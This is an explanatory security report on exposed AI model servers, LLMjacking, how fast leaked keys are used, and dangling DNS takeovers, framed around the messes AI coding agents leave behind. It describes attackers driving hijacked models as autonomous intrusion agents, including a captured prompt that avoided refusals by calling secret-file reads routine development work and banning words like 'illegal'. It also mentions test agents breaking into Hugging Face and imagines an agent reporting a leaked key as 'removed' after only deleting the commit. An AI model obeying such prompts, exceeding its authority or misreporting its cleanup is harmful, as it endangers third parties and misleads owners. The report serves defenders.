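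Until late that month, the real gateway had no login by default. It also treated any connection that came through a reverse proxy, a program that passes on outside requests, as if it came from the same machine. This is especially dangerous with tunnels, because the tunnel program usually runs on the same machine and similarly passes on strangers' requests. A service that trusts local connections may then accept requests from anyone on the internet.

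Other decoys show what attackers want from such software. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents, and reported in October 2026 that one intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to use its agent to analyse information about other targets. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 3,000 attempts to steal keys from decoys of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to paid AI services. A successful attempt would have given the attacker the gateway's master key and the owner's keys for every connected service.

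### What hijackers do with an exposed model

Security companies call the theft of access to AI models LLMjacking. The hijacker avoids the cost of running the model and stays anonymous, since the AI provider sees only the victim's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports underground markets for AI credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR's $600,000 theft is the same kind of crime. If the hijacked server is an open model server with no paid account behind it, however, the owner loses mainly computing time.

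Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a group that finds open model servers and MCP servers through Shodan and Censys, and starts trying to exploit them within hours of their appearing in the results. Those hours are measured from the listing, so the total time from going online to being attacked could be days longer for a server on an obscure port.

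Other people may then use the stolen server without knowing whose it is. In August 2026, somebody found a decoy model server and added it to a list of "free" models, according to SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*. A real coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent its session history, the contents of its working folders and a list of its tools. An exposed model can therefore also expose the data of people who believe it is free to use. Zenity saw less innocent use by a group whose five-agent system switched to a decoy whenever its paid credits ran out.

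Attackers also use hijacked models to plan break-ins. On June 12, 2026, Clark's team at the security company Sysdig watched someone connect an attack tool to an open Ollama server. The tool used the model to identify software on a target, write exploits, extract passwords and choose the next command. The tool's author added new stages over about eight hours. Clark says the purpose may have been legitimate because all the targets were on private practice networks, though it was not legitimate to use the server without permission.

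Zenity's decoys received instructions to attack a real French online shop. A hijacker had set up Strix, a program that uses AI to test websites for weaknesses, to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* says the company's sensors blocked the attack before it finished, and repeated retry commands suggest that a person was steering it.

The most ambitious instructions reached a decoy run by the security company Symantec in the summer of 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The attackers thought the decoy was an open model and sent it their complete prompt. They gave it about 74 tools and told it to scan for targets, break into websites, copy databases, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To prevent refusals, they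 described reading secret files as ordinary development work and banned words such as "illegal" from the replies.

If other AI agents leave services open, the same agent might use an open model server for its reasoning or target an open database. However, Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, points out that the decoy didn't run any of the tools. The capture shows what the attackers intended, not how often the agent succeeds. Most of the 127,000 other requests to the decoy were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for settings files.

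### Whether AI has made attackers faster

Attackers' use of AI has grown from almost nothing in under two years. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) used an SSH decoy with hidden instructions that an AI agent might obey, and timed the responses to tell agents from people and ordinary scripts. In about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts.

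By November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency said attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC also warned that attackers can now take only minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

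That warning concerns the kind of exposure an agent might leave, but it is a judgement from handling incidents, not a measurement of how soon attacks begin. Three weeks earlier, officials had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, since attackers can exploit old mistakes more often without making much use of new flaws.

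The decoys don't show a clear speed-up.

| Decoy | Year | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH with a guessable password (Unit 42) | 2021 | First successful login | 3.1 hours on average |
| SSH and Telnet (APNIC) | Reported in 2026 | First contact | Under 1 hour |
| Agent gateway (Fogel and Cohen) | 2026 | First exploit for its protocol | Within hours |
| Model server on a Raspberry Pi (Kaspersky) | 2026 | First questions about its abilities | About 4 hours |
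| 14 model servers (Lenhard) | 2026 | First malicious request | Within 5 hours |

The measured events differ too much to show a trend, and several of the 2026 results come from a single decoy. If anything, hostile visitors first reached model servers in 2026 about as fast as they got into SSH servers five years earlier. Lenhard concludes that scanners will find an open model server within minutes, but the only time given for the decoys is five hours.

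AI might make little difference to how soon an open SSH server or database is attacked, because ordinary scripts already find and enter these, and a language model can't send packets any faster than ZMap. AI is more likely to matter for systems that no script was written for, such as a home-made dashboard with a broken login. A person used to have to look at such a page and work out what it offered, which was rarely worth the time. An AI agent can do this for thousands of pages with little human effort. The hackers who attacked METR in May 2026 were already using agents to examine newly deployed services. Agents build many one-off applications, so this would make the services they leave open more dangerous, even if the time before a standard service is attacked stayed the same.

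Investigators may have trouble seeing the change. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI assistance often leaves no sign in security records, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any company can prove. Some of the clearest evidence comes from prompts and coding sessions that hackers accidentally left online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos studied this material and found attackers of all skill levels using AI models. Repeating Unit 42's experiment with the same services and the same weak passwords would directly measure how much the time to attack has changed for the simplest targets. A fair test of AI's effect would also need decoys of one-off web applications, each designed differently so that no prepared script could recognise them.

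## Planted keys: how soon a leaked credential is used

Outsiders find leaked keys by searching public text, not by probing machines. When an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key leaks on GitHub, somebody often tries it within ten minutes. When a key leaks elsewhere, the first attempt can take days or never come. Most early attempts only check whether the key works, and it is often unclear whether the person checking is a criminal.

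### How the experiments work

Researchers measure these times with planted keys, which are working but harmless credentials that they leak on purpose. Nearly all the experiments use AWS keys and follow the same steps:

1. The researcher sets up an AWS account that contains nothing of value and creates a key with few permissions.
2. The researcher leaves the key in a single place, such as one GitHub repository. Anyone who later uses it must have found it there or received a copy from someone who did.
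3. AWS logs each request that arrives with the key, including the time, the sender's internet address and the action requested.

AWS keys are easy to search for because most of their identifiers start with the same four letters, AKIA. Each identifier works only with its secret key, but people tend to leak both together. Meli, McNiece and Reaves, in *How Bad Can It Git?*, found the secret key within five lines of the identifier in at least 80% of the files from their live search of GitHub.

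An unused key is weak evidence that nobody saw it, because the log doesn't record anyone who copies a key without trying it, including attackers who recognise the bait. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes a criminal group that apparently blocklisted AWS accounts that leaked keys suspiciously often. Unit 42 got around this by creating a new account for each leak. Nobody used the keys that it first published in Base64, a common way of re-encoding text, although free tools can find those too.

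### Why GitHub is so easy to watch

GitHub publishes a feed of public activity across the site. A program can request the latest events every few minutes, download the changes they list and search them for anything that looks like a key. This lets a watcher find leaked keys in projects they didn't know existed.

GitHub announced in *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018) that its public events feed would run five minutes behind. According to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024), the delay gives GitHub's scanner a head start on attackers. GitHub now warns that events can take from 30 seconds to six hours to appear.

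GitHub's search function was a faster way to find new files, at least in 2018. Meli and colleagues uploaded a known piece of text every minute for a day and timed how long each upload took to appear in search results. The median was 20 seconds, and the slowest took just over four minutes. They also found that one account could see about 99% of the new files matching their queries without exceeding GitHub's search limits.

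The researchers used this method for almost six months, ending in April 2018, to look for keys to 11 popular platforms and for private cryptographic keys. They found about 1,800 different keys on a typical day, and more than 100,000 repositories contained at least one. They never tested the keys, but they estimated from a sample reviewed by hand that 89% were sensitive. Secrets are still being leaked. GitHub counted more than 39 million in 2024, and GitGuardian was still finding them in Claude Code's commits at the end of 2025.

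Sites without such a feed attract much less attention. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* planted AWS keys on three code-hosting sites. Strangers used the GitHub key 43 times in the first hour and the GitLab key twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket key for 48 hours. GitLab lets a program sort projects by latest activity, which takes more work than reading a feed, and Bitbucket has no such filter. The test used only one public repository per site, which is a very small sample, but the ranking makes sense given how each site works.

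### How much the place matters

In 2024 Clutch Security planted AWS keys in many of the places where developers share code or ask for help. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports how long attackers took to use them.

| Where Clutch left the key | First use |
|---|---|
| GitHub; Docker Hub (ready-made containers) | Within minutes |
| PyPI (Python packages); Pastebin (text snippets); Postman Community (a developer forum) | Within several hours |
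| GitLab; Crates.io (Rust packages); public GitHub gists (code snippets); JSFiddle; Stack Overflow; Reddit; Quora | 1 to 5 days |
| npm (JavaScript packages); private GitHub gists | None |

Attackers took days to use keys planted in public gists, even though GitHub hosts gists, so a site's popularity can't fully explain how soon a leaked key is used. The npm result is surprising because npm is a large public registry that anyone can monitor. Treating npm as safe based on this one test would be risky.

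Other experiments found different times for keys planted in the same places. In a ramimac.me experiment in April 2024, a key planted on GitLab had not been used after a week, whereas one that Truffle Security planted there about two years later was used twice within an hour. More people may be watching GitLab now, or the difference may be chance.

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test by Entro, which sells protection for this kind of credential. Entro leaked keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came 17 minutes after the leak on average, and nine minutes at the fastest. That average is hard to reconcile with Clutch's results for Reddit and Pastebin, and Cabra doesn't give separate times for each site.

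Keys on ordinary websites seem to go longer before anyone tries them. For *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (2024), Pack hid one in the source code of an online shop with a fair number of visitors. Somebody using a VPN tried it once, three days later. Pack points out that a crawler could have collected it well before that. *Keys on Doormats* (March 2026), a study of live web pages, identified 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services.

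How soon attackers use a key that an agent leaks therefore depends more on where the agent leaks it than on the type of key. If an agent commits a settings file to a public GitHub project, an attacker may try the key in it before the agent finishes its next task, while the same file posted in a Stack Overflow question could go unused for days.

### Private repositories that became public

A developer can also leak a key by making a private repository public, which an agent with access to the developer's GitHub account can do with one command. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live AWS key in each of 75 private repositories, then made each one public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories in each group.

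The first outside use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight. Nobody outside tried any of the keys from the 60-second group, whose repositories were public for only a minute. The test's author, peternovakdev, had expected a minute to be long enough for someone to try a key, and concluded that the watchers rely on GitHub's public feed. The feed's five-minute delay fits this well, because these repositories would be private again before the feed listed them. With only 15 repositories in the group, the true chance of someone using a key could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

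Making a repository private again did not stop anyone who had already copied the key from using it. Of the 139 outside uses, 38 came after the repository was private again.

Codatus plans to charge $99 a month for a service that warns customers about changes like this, so an alarming result is good for its business. Its numbers are less dramatic than its claim that after six minutes "the internet is reading it". One operation tried keys from 32 repositories, another from eight and a third from two. Even if these didn't overlap, outsiders tried at most 42 of the 75 keys, so at least 18 of the 60 keys that were public for more than a minute went unused during the test.

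### Who uses the keys

The first use of a leaked key isn't necessarily criminal. Pack's GitHub keys drew so many attempts within minutes that Pack switched off the email alerts, but almost all of them came from a single company, which Pack doesn't name. A company that warns people about leaks has a good reason to try a key, because it can check that the key still works before sending a warning. Pack had also given the repository a name that any researcher would recognise as a test, which may have put some criminals off.

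The visitors in the Codatus test also mostly just checked the keys. One operation, working from two internet addresses, made 126 of the 139 requests. It only asked AWS which account each key belonged to, and it kept asking for a day. Another eight requests came from a machine running TruffleHog, a free tool for finding secrets. The last five came from a machine that listed the servers and databases in two of the accounts. Nobody tried to start a server or run up a bill.

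The log doesn't show whether the operation behind the 126 requests was a security company keeping its records current or a criminal building a stock of working keys to sell. A harmless-looking query can be preparation for theft. In Entro's test, one visitor asked how much the account was spending and another listed the AI models the account could use. Attackers then tried hundreds of times to run models, but failed because Entro had blocked this.

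Several other tests recorded clear abuse within minutes. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso leaked an AWS key on GitHub after finding that thieves had been running AI models on victims' accounts. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that within minutes someone was using the bait key to power a website offering sexual chats with AI characters. The thief in METR's case also wanted access to AI models.

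In Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, an attacker sent more than 1,000 requests to start servers, all of the largest type available, within a minute of the leak. That is too fast for someone relying on a feed with a five-minute delay, so the attacker may have used GitHub's search or another source. Comparitech logged requests from 547 internet addresses across its tests, but attackers often send each request through a different proxy, so there may have been far fewer people involved.

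Unit 42 investigated a criminal business built on leaked keys. It named the operation EleKtra-Leak and believes it had been running since at least December 2020. The group continuously copied public GitHub repositories and searched them for AWS keys. Unit 42 committed keys in randomly chosen files and immediately removed them from the current version. The group still found the keys in the project's history and began using them within five minutes.

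AWS had already restricted the keys, so Unit 42 lifted the restrictions to see what the group would do. A script surveyed the account, changed its network rules and started large servers in every region it could reach. This took more than 400 requests and seven minutes. The servers then mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace.

From August 30 to October 6, 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 separate miners paying into the group's wallet. Each was probably a hijacked AWS server. The count is good evidence that the group had real victims, but it doesn't show that 474 people leaked keys on GitHub, because an attacker can start many servers with one stolen key, and Unit 42 suspects that the group obtained some keys in other ways.

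AI agents can also use leaked keys, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Attackers already use AI after getting in. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an intruder who took AWS keys from a public storage folder in November 2025 and gained full control of the account in under ten minutes, apparently with a language model's help. That time is counted from the break-in, so it doesn't include how long the keys had been public.

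### What providers do about leaked keys

GitHub scans public repositories for keys automatically and for free. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns that the scanner recognises. If the company that issued a key takes part in GitHub's partner programme, GitHub reports the key to that company, which decides what to do. GitHub can also block an upload that contains a recognisable key, although a contributor can override this.

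Some companies cancel a leaked key at once. GitHub (2024) announced that Anthropic would revoke any Anthropic key GitHub found in a public repository and notify the owner. AWS instead applies a "quarantine", which blocks certain actions but leaves the key working. AWS says that disabling a key could interrupt a customer's running systems. This is a reasonable concern, since a company's website might depend on the key, but it means the owner still has to disable the key.

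The quarantine has arrived at very different speeds.

| Test | First outside use | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, GitHub, 2023 | Within 5 minutes | Within 2 minutes |
| ramimac.me, GitLab with paid scanning, 2024 | None reported | After 22 seconds |
| Permiso, GitHub, 2024 | Within minutes | After 37 days |
| Codatus, GitHub, 2026 | After 6 minutes | After 4.5 to 9 hours |

AWS warned Permiso on the day of the leak, according to SC Media, but didn't restrict the key until weeks later. The delay in the Codatus test might have to do with how GitHub scans a newly public repository rather than a new commit. None of these sources explains the differences, so an owner can't count on a key being quarantined before the first thief gets to it.

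The quarantine also blocks only the actions on a list. Sysdig's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* reports that AWS added about 29 actions in October 2024, including five for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's current list includes starting servers, creating users, running Bedrock models and reading stored files. It doesn't include shutting down running servers or reading passwords from AWS's own password store, so an attacker can still do both if the key originally allowed them.

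No policy of this kind can restrict a root key, which controls an entire AWS account. One in six of the 64,024 leaked AWS keys in Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* was a root key.

In August 2026 Truffle Security checked 7,590 ordinary user keys that had leaked and still worked. Only 12% of their users were under quarantine. The share among all leaked keys could be higher, because owners who notice a quarantine may delete the key, which removes it from the sample. But 112 users were under a version of the quarantine that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left a restricted key working for about three years or more.

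Protection is less consistent for other AI services and for small providers. In autumn 2025 GitHub (2025) added patterns to detect keys to DeepSeek, Mistral, Cohere and Google's Gemini, but apparently only to alert the repository's owner. If so, GitHub didn't pass those keys to the AI companies, and a key stayed live unless the owner read the alert and revoked it. Krebs on Security (2025) describes a key to xAI's internal models that stayed public for two months.

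A small provider has to give its keys a recognisable format and build a system to respond to reports. The payments company Paddle did this only in November 2025 and now revokes leaked keys automatically (Paddle, *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys*, 2025). Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, has also joined GitHub's programme, but it notifies the customer and leaves the key active. If an agent leaks the password to a company's own database, no outside provider can cancel it.

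Scanning repositories also doesn't protect keys that leak elsewhere. METR's key was on a server with a broken login, and the physician's Gemini key was in the code that a web application sent to visitors.

### Deleting the commit after ten minutes

Suppose an agent commits a settings file containing a working AWS key to a public GitHub project. It notices the mistake, deletes the commit ten minutes later and reports that it has removed the key. Going by the experiments, events could run like this:

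| Time after the commit | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The file may be visible in search results, if search is as fast as in 2018 |
| 2 minutes | AWS restricts the key, if it acts as fast as it did for Unit 42 |
| 5 minutes | The commit appears in GitHub's public feed |
| 6 to 8 minutes | A stranger copies the key and tries it |
| 10 minutes | The agent deletes the commit, and the project page looks clean |
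| Hours or days later | Strangers with a copy can still use the key |

The agent's deletion comes a few minutes too late, and even an earlier one might have failed. GitHub keeps deleted commits, and anyone who knows a commit's hash, the long code that identifies it, can still open it. Meli and colleagues confirmed this for both methods GitHub recommended at the time for removing sensitive data, and they recovered the hashes of deleted commits from the public feed.

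An outside archive stores the feed's events for years. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used it to find commits that developers had tried to erase since 2020. Reporting the secrets in them earned $25,000 in bug bounties. An attacker may not need the archive, because GitHub accepts shortened commit hashes. Truffle Security points out that there are 65,536 possible four-character hashes, few enough for a program to try them all.

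Replacing the key with a placeholder in a new commit is weaker still, because anyone can read the old version in the project's history. In Truffle Security's study of GitLab and Bitbucket, developers had done this in 33% of the repositories that contained a working secret.

Copies of leaked keys also spread beyond GitHub. Truffle Security found 8,482 working AWS keys in public datasets on Hugging Face, mostly in collections of public code assembled to train AI models. Deleting a key from the original project does not remove these copies.

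Revoking the key makes every copy useless at once. If the agent had revoked the key at minute ten, a thief would have had a few minutes with it instead of days. EleKtra-Leak's script took only seven minutes to start its servers, so the owner would still have to look for anything an intruder had created before the key was revoked.

Clutch has argued that replacing leaked keys regularly is not enough. Its press release, published by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, says attackers used keys at the same rate when the researchers replaced them every hour. But the researchers also leaked each replacement, so attackers got a new working key every time. The test shows that hourly replacement is too slow to protect a key that keeps leaking, not that attackers can use a key after its owner has revoked it.

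A leaked key can be revoked before people watching for leaks use it, if nobody has to approve the revocation. Truffle Security built an automatic check that found a leaked GitHub access token and revoked it 12 seconds after the upload, much sooner than any stranger had used one of the company's planted keys. An agent could trigger the same kind of check, but only if it has permission to revoke the key. Many developers don't have that permission, and an agent that can only edit files has to tell someone who can revoke the key.

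## Abandoned web names: how often they are hijacked

From 2020 to 2023, criminals took over more than 17,000 abandoned web names, many of them belonging to well-known organisations. To take over a name, they only had to re-create a cloud resource that its owner had deleted. They used most of the names to push gambling and pornography sites up search results. Researchers know roughly how long the criminals kept the names, but not how soon after the deletion they took them over.

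### How a test site came to advertise pornography

In February 2025, search results began to show pornography on a website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, traced the pages to an abandoned test application. The hijacking went roughly like this:

1. Somebody at the CDC created a web application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and named it "ahbdotnetappwithsqldb".
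2. The CDC added a DNS record that sent visitors from ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov to the application.
3. Somebody deleted the application, which freed its name on Azure, but left the DNS record in place.
4. A stranger found the record, opened an Azure account and created a site with the freed name.
5. Anyone who followed a link to ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov now reached the stranger's site.

The prize was the CDC's reputation, which made search engines rank the new pages highly.

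A hijacker can sometimes collect login cookies too, but which ones depends on whether the owner deleted a storage folder or a web application. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* that someone who takes over a storage folder controls only the pages and can read only the cookies that scripts on a page can see. Someone who takes over a web application receives each visitor's full request, including cookies that browsers hide from scripts. Websites often hide login cookies from scripts, so an abandoned application is usually more dangerous than an abandoned folder.

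Browsers send some cookies only over encrypted connections, but the hijacker can easily get the certificate needed to set one up, because free certificate authorities check only that the applicant controls the site at that name. Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* that researchers had paid too little attention to attackers who control a neighbouring subdomain, since these attackers have more power than an ordinary malicious website.

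### How many names strangers could take

*All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) searched the subdomains of the 10,000 most popular websites and 2,700 university domains, among others. It found 467 exploitable DNS records, on 277 of the popular sites (2.8%) and 52 of the university domains (1.9%). Besides cloud addresses and expired domains, the study checked only nine outside services, such as online shop builders, so it will have missed exploitable records that pointed to other services.

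Silent Push's *DANGLEGEDDON* (2026) gives much larger numbers. The security company examined about 12,500 domains, concentrating on Microsoft's cloud, and found some 16,000 dangling subdomains. It automated the takeover of about 4,000 of them. Another 5,000 or so were safe because the provider would not let a stranger claim them. The outcome for the remaining 7,000 or so is unclear.

The average company probably has fewer dangling records than this suggests. Silent Push chose organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, a group that includes many governments and very large companies. The records are also unevenly spread, with 1,437 under one car manufacturer's domain.

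Silent Push, which sells a tool for finding such records, estimates that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, assuming attackers used hijacked names to paralyse whole industries. But it acknowledges that a hijacked subdomain isn't itself an intrusion, and that attackers can reach internal systems only if the owner has made other mistakes.

### How many names criminals have taken

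Frieß and colleagues were the first to count real hijacks on a large scale. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud platforms, and three years later the list had grown to 3.1 million. Every week they downloaded each name's home page and looked for sudden changes, such as a new language or thousands of new pages.

Owners sometimes redesign their sites, so a change alone is weak evidence of hijacking. But when the pages of unrelated companies changed in the same way at about the same time, an outsider was probably responsible. The researchers checked these groups of pages by hand and turned their common features, such as the misspelling "Comming soon", into signatures. They then searched the whole collection for matching sites.

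The researchers counted 20,904 hijacks of 17,698 different names. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. About three-quarters of the pages they collected were meant to manipulate search engines, and the average hijacked site had nearly 32,000 pages. They found almost no malware, although earlier researchers had expected it to be one of the main dangers.

Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year. These times run from the first malicious page the researchers saw to the day the owner corrected the DNS record.

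Over the three years, criminals took about one in 175 of the monitored names. The risk for a dangling record was higher, because most of the names were in normal use. Frieß and colleagues don't report how many names were dangling and free to claim. If 5% were at some point, criminals took about one in nine of those, and if only 1% were, they took more than half.

The count probably misses quiet hijackers, because the method depends on many sites changing in the same way. Someone who took over one company's name to collect its mail, and put up a copy of the old page, would not have matched any signature. The researchers also searched criminal markets for stolen login cookies and found 83, linked to three of the hijacked subdomains, so hijackers do steal cookies, but nobody knows how often.

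### Chosen names and random addresses

In every hijack that Frieß and colleagues found, the owner had been free to choose the resource's name. For example, the owner of an Azure web application chooses its name, which anyone can see in the DNS record. Once the owner deletes the application, a stranger can claim the same name on the first attempt.

A server's IP address is harder for an attacker to get, because released addresses return to a pool shared by all customers and the provider assigns them at random. Demirkapi notes in *Secrets and Shadows* that a DNS record pointing to the address is dangling as soon as the customer releases it.

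Frieß and colleagues found no takeovers of released cloud addresses, although the names they monitored included some that pointed to addresses. They also found no hijacks on Google's cloud, which assigns names at random. Researchers had expected criminals to target released addresses. Bishop Fox's *Fishing the AWS IP Pool for Dangling Domains* (2015) described how to search for them in Amazon's pool. According to Frieß and colleagues, a 2018 study led by Kevin Borgolte found more than 700,000 domains that pointed to available cloud addresses, and estimated that attackers could afford to obtain a particular one.

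They attribute this to criminals taking whatever is cheapest. Servers were hijacked too. Azure also lets customers choose a name for a virtual machine, and 1,965 of the hijacks used such names.

Assigning addresses at random gives less protection when an attacker would accept any of many addresses than when the attacker needs a particular one. If a provider has a million free addresses, getting a particular one takes about a million draws on average. But if 1,000 of them still have DNS records, an attacker who would accept any of those needs only about 1,000 draws to get the first.

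Intruder's *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* shows how cheap the second approach has become. The company's researchers repeatedly requested Amazon addresses until they received ones that Treasury subdomains still pointed to, and took over five subdomains this way. Faisal's *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (2026) adds that the 48-hour sweep produced 28 takeovers in all, and that Amazon has no plans to close the loophole.

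The absence of address takeovers before 2023 therefore reflects what criminals preferred at the time. Those preferences could change, and for some criminals they may already have. Assetnote's *Eliminating Dangling Elastic IP Takeovers with Ghostbuster* (2022) reports a growing number of such takeovers at companies of all sizes. Security researchers seeking rewards may have carried out many of these, and they would have had no reason to upload the spam that Frieß and colleagues were searching for.

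The CDC's hijackers took over resources on EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, according to Portal and Burton. An EC2 server's standard name contains its IP address, so the hijackers probably had to obtain that address to take over the name. If so, at least one criminal group was obtaining such addresses by 2025.

### Hazy Hawk

Infoblox, the security company that published Portal and Burton's research, calls the CDC's hijackers Hazy Hawk. Since at least December 2023, they have hijacked names belonging to dozens of large organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, the state of Alabama and the consulting firm Deloitte. Hazy Hawk may be one group or several that buy hijacked names from the same supplier.

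The pages usually promise a video. A visitor who clicks it passes through other websites that check the visitor's device and location. On one of the CDC links, a visitor using a VPN saw only a message that the site had detected a proxy. Blocking these visitors also helps keep investigators out. Other visitors ended up at scams. Some pages request permission to send notifications, which lets the scammers keep reaching people after they close the page.

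Portal and Burton find it striking that a group with such good access uses it for ordinary fraud rather than espionage. Frieß and colleagues found the same commercial motive in the earlier hijacks, where gambling sites paid the hijackers for each visitor and paid them more for each new account.

In 2025, Portal and Burton thought that few criminals had the skill to hijack abandoned web names. Cloud providers respond differently to requests for deleted resources, so Hazy Hawk probably had to check many names by hand. It probably also paid for passive DNS data to find forgotten names.

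AI has since made the manual part much easier. Silent Push used Claude Opus 5 to match domains against a public list of vulnerable services, and within hours had a script that could take over all the vulnerable names. It also found several vulnerable providers that were not on the list. Silent Push already had a large DNS database, though, and most criminals would have to buy or collect such data.

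Criminals still want domains with good reputations. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (October 2026) describes attackers who gained access to government and school domains to promote illegal gambling. Domain shadowing means adding new subdomains to somebody else's domain, which is different from hijacking an abandoned name, but both methods exploit the domain's reputation.

### How soon a hijacker arrives

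None of these studies measured the time from deleting a resource to the first hijack. Frieß and colleagues saw sites go offline and later return with spam, but they report only how long the spam stayed up. A few individual cases give some idea of how quickly a hijack can follow.

The hijacking with the clearest dates involved a French government website for the 2024 Olympic Games. The government took the site down after the event but forgot to remove its DNS record. Hazy Hawk was using the name by November, at most about four months after the Games began to wind down in August.

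Other names stayed free although they would have been valuable. In *It's By Design*, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found that a former download address for Microsoft's Azure command-line program may have been available to anyone from April 11 to April 30, 2024. Nobody had taken it before they claimed it. They also claimed the storage name "accountname", which appears as an example in many tutorials.

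Hijackers are probably slower than the people who watch GitHub for keys, because no public feed announces deleted cloud resources and an attacker has to keep checking old names. This is a guess, though. Silent Push looks up every name in its database once a day, so it can notice a dangling record on the day it appears. A criminal with similar data and a ready script could claim the name the same day.

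Researchers could settle the question with an experiment like those with planted keys. They would create cloud resources under domains they own, delete the resources but leave the DNS records in place, and wait. Some of the domains would need to be old and respected, because hijackers prefer these. Nearly all the domains in Frieß and colleagues' count were more than a year old, and most were more than a decade old.

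### What providers do to stop it

In 2016 Liu and colleagues thought it would be far too expensive for Microsoft to keep a record of every name each customer had used. Microsoft has since found ways to protect some of these names, which probably explains why nearly a third of the dangling subdomains Silent Push found could not be claimed.

Amazon partly addressed the problem on March 12, 2026, when it introduced storage folder names that belong to a particular customer account. CYFIRMA's *DEAD INFRASTRUCTURE HIJACKING* describes this as the most important structural protection so far. Customers are still largely responsible for protecting other resources. AWS advises them to monitor their DNS records and check that the resources those records point to still exist in their own accounts.

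Some common advice does little to stop hijackers. Silent Push recommends publishing a CAA record, which lists the certificate authorities that may issue certificates for a domain, but Frieß and colleagues point out that a hijacker can open an account with one of those authorities. DNSSEC, which protects DNS records against tampering, doesn't help either, because the hijacker doesn't change the record.

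An owner can also subscribe to public certificate log alerts, which usually arrive within hours of a new certificate. But only 18% of the hijacked names in Frieß and colleagues' data had a valid certificate, so these alerts would probably have missed most of the hijacks.

The most reliable protection costs nothing. If the owner deletes the DNS record before the cloud resource, the record never dangles.

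### Test deployments that agents delete

No study has counted the dangling records that agents leave behind, so we can only infer that this evidence applies to them. But the CDC's forgotten application closely resembles their work, since a coding agent may create and delete many test sites like it.

Most of these deletions should be harmless, because a test site usually runs under the name the cloud provider gives it and so leaves no dangling record under the owner's domain. An agent is more likely to add such a record when a client has to see the site under the company's own name or when a login system accepts only approved domains.

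If the agent deletes the site before the DNS record that points to it, anyone can claim the site's name. Agents often add random characters to the name to avoid clashes, but this gives no protection because the DNS record shows the full name and a stranger can copy it. Random names help only when the provider assigns them and doesn't let customers request a particular one.

An agent may have full control of a cloud account but no access to the company's DNS settings, which another team often manages. It can then delete a site but not the DNS record that points to it. The safe course is to leave the site running until somebody has removed the record, even though this makes the clean-up look unfinished.

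A university's domain would probably attract hijackers much more than a start-up's new one. Among organisations that use agents, those with the most to lose are therefore likely to be old and well known, with thousands of DNS records that nobody reviews.

### Names that something still calls

A deleted resource can be dangerous if some program still uses its old address, even when the owner has no DNS record pointing to it. Between January and April 2024, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found more than 8,000 deleted Azure resources whose names still appeared in Microsoft's own public code, container images and packages, and anyone could have claimed those names.

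Some of the programs would have run whatever they received. One script in Microsoft's tutorials downloaded a Java program from a deleted address and ran it. An old container image looked for Python packages on an abandoned Azure site, and would have used the site's version of a package instead of the official one if the site's had a higher version number. The researchers did not test an attack on the image because testing one might have harmed real systems.

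Microsoft moved the installer for its Azure command-line program and gave up its original download address, but one of the company's bots still proposed a new release with the old address. An automatic check stopped the release because the link was dead. The link would have worked if an attacker had already claimed the address. After the researchers claimed it, they saw computers trying to download the installer from it. Two agents on the same project could easily make the same mistake if one deleted a server that the other's script still needed.

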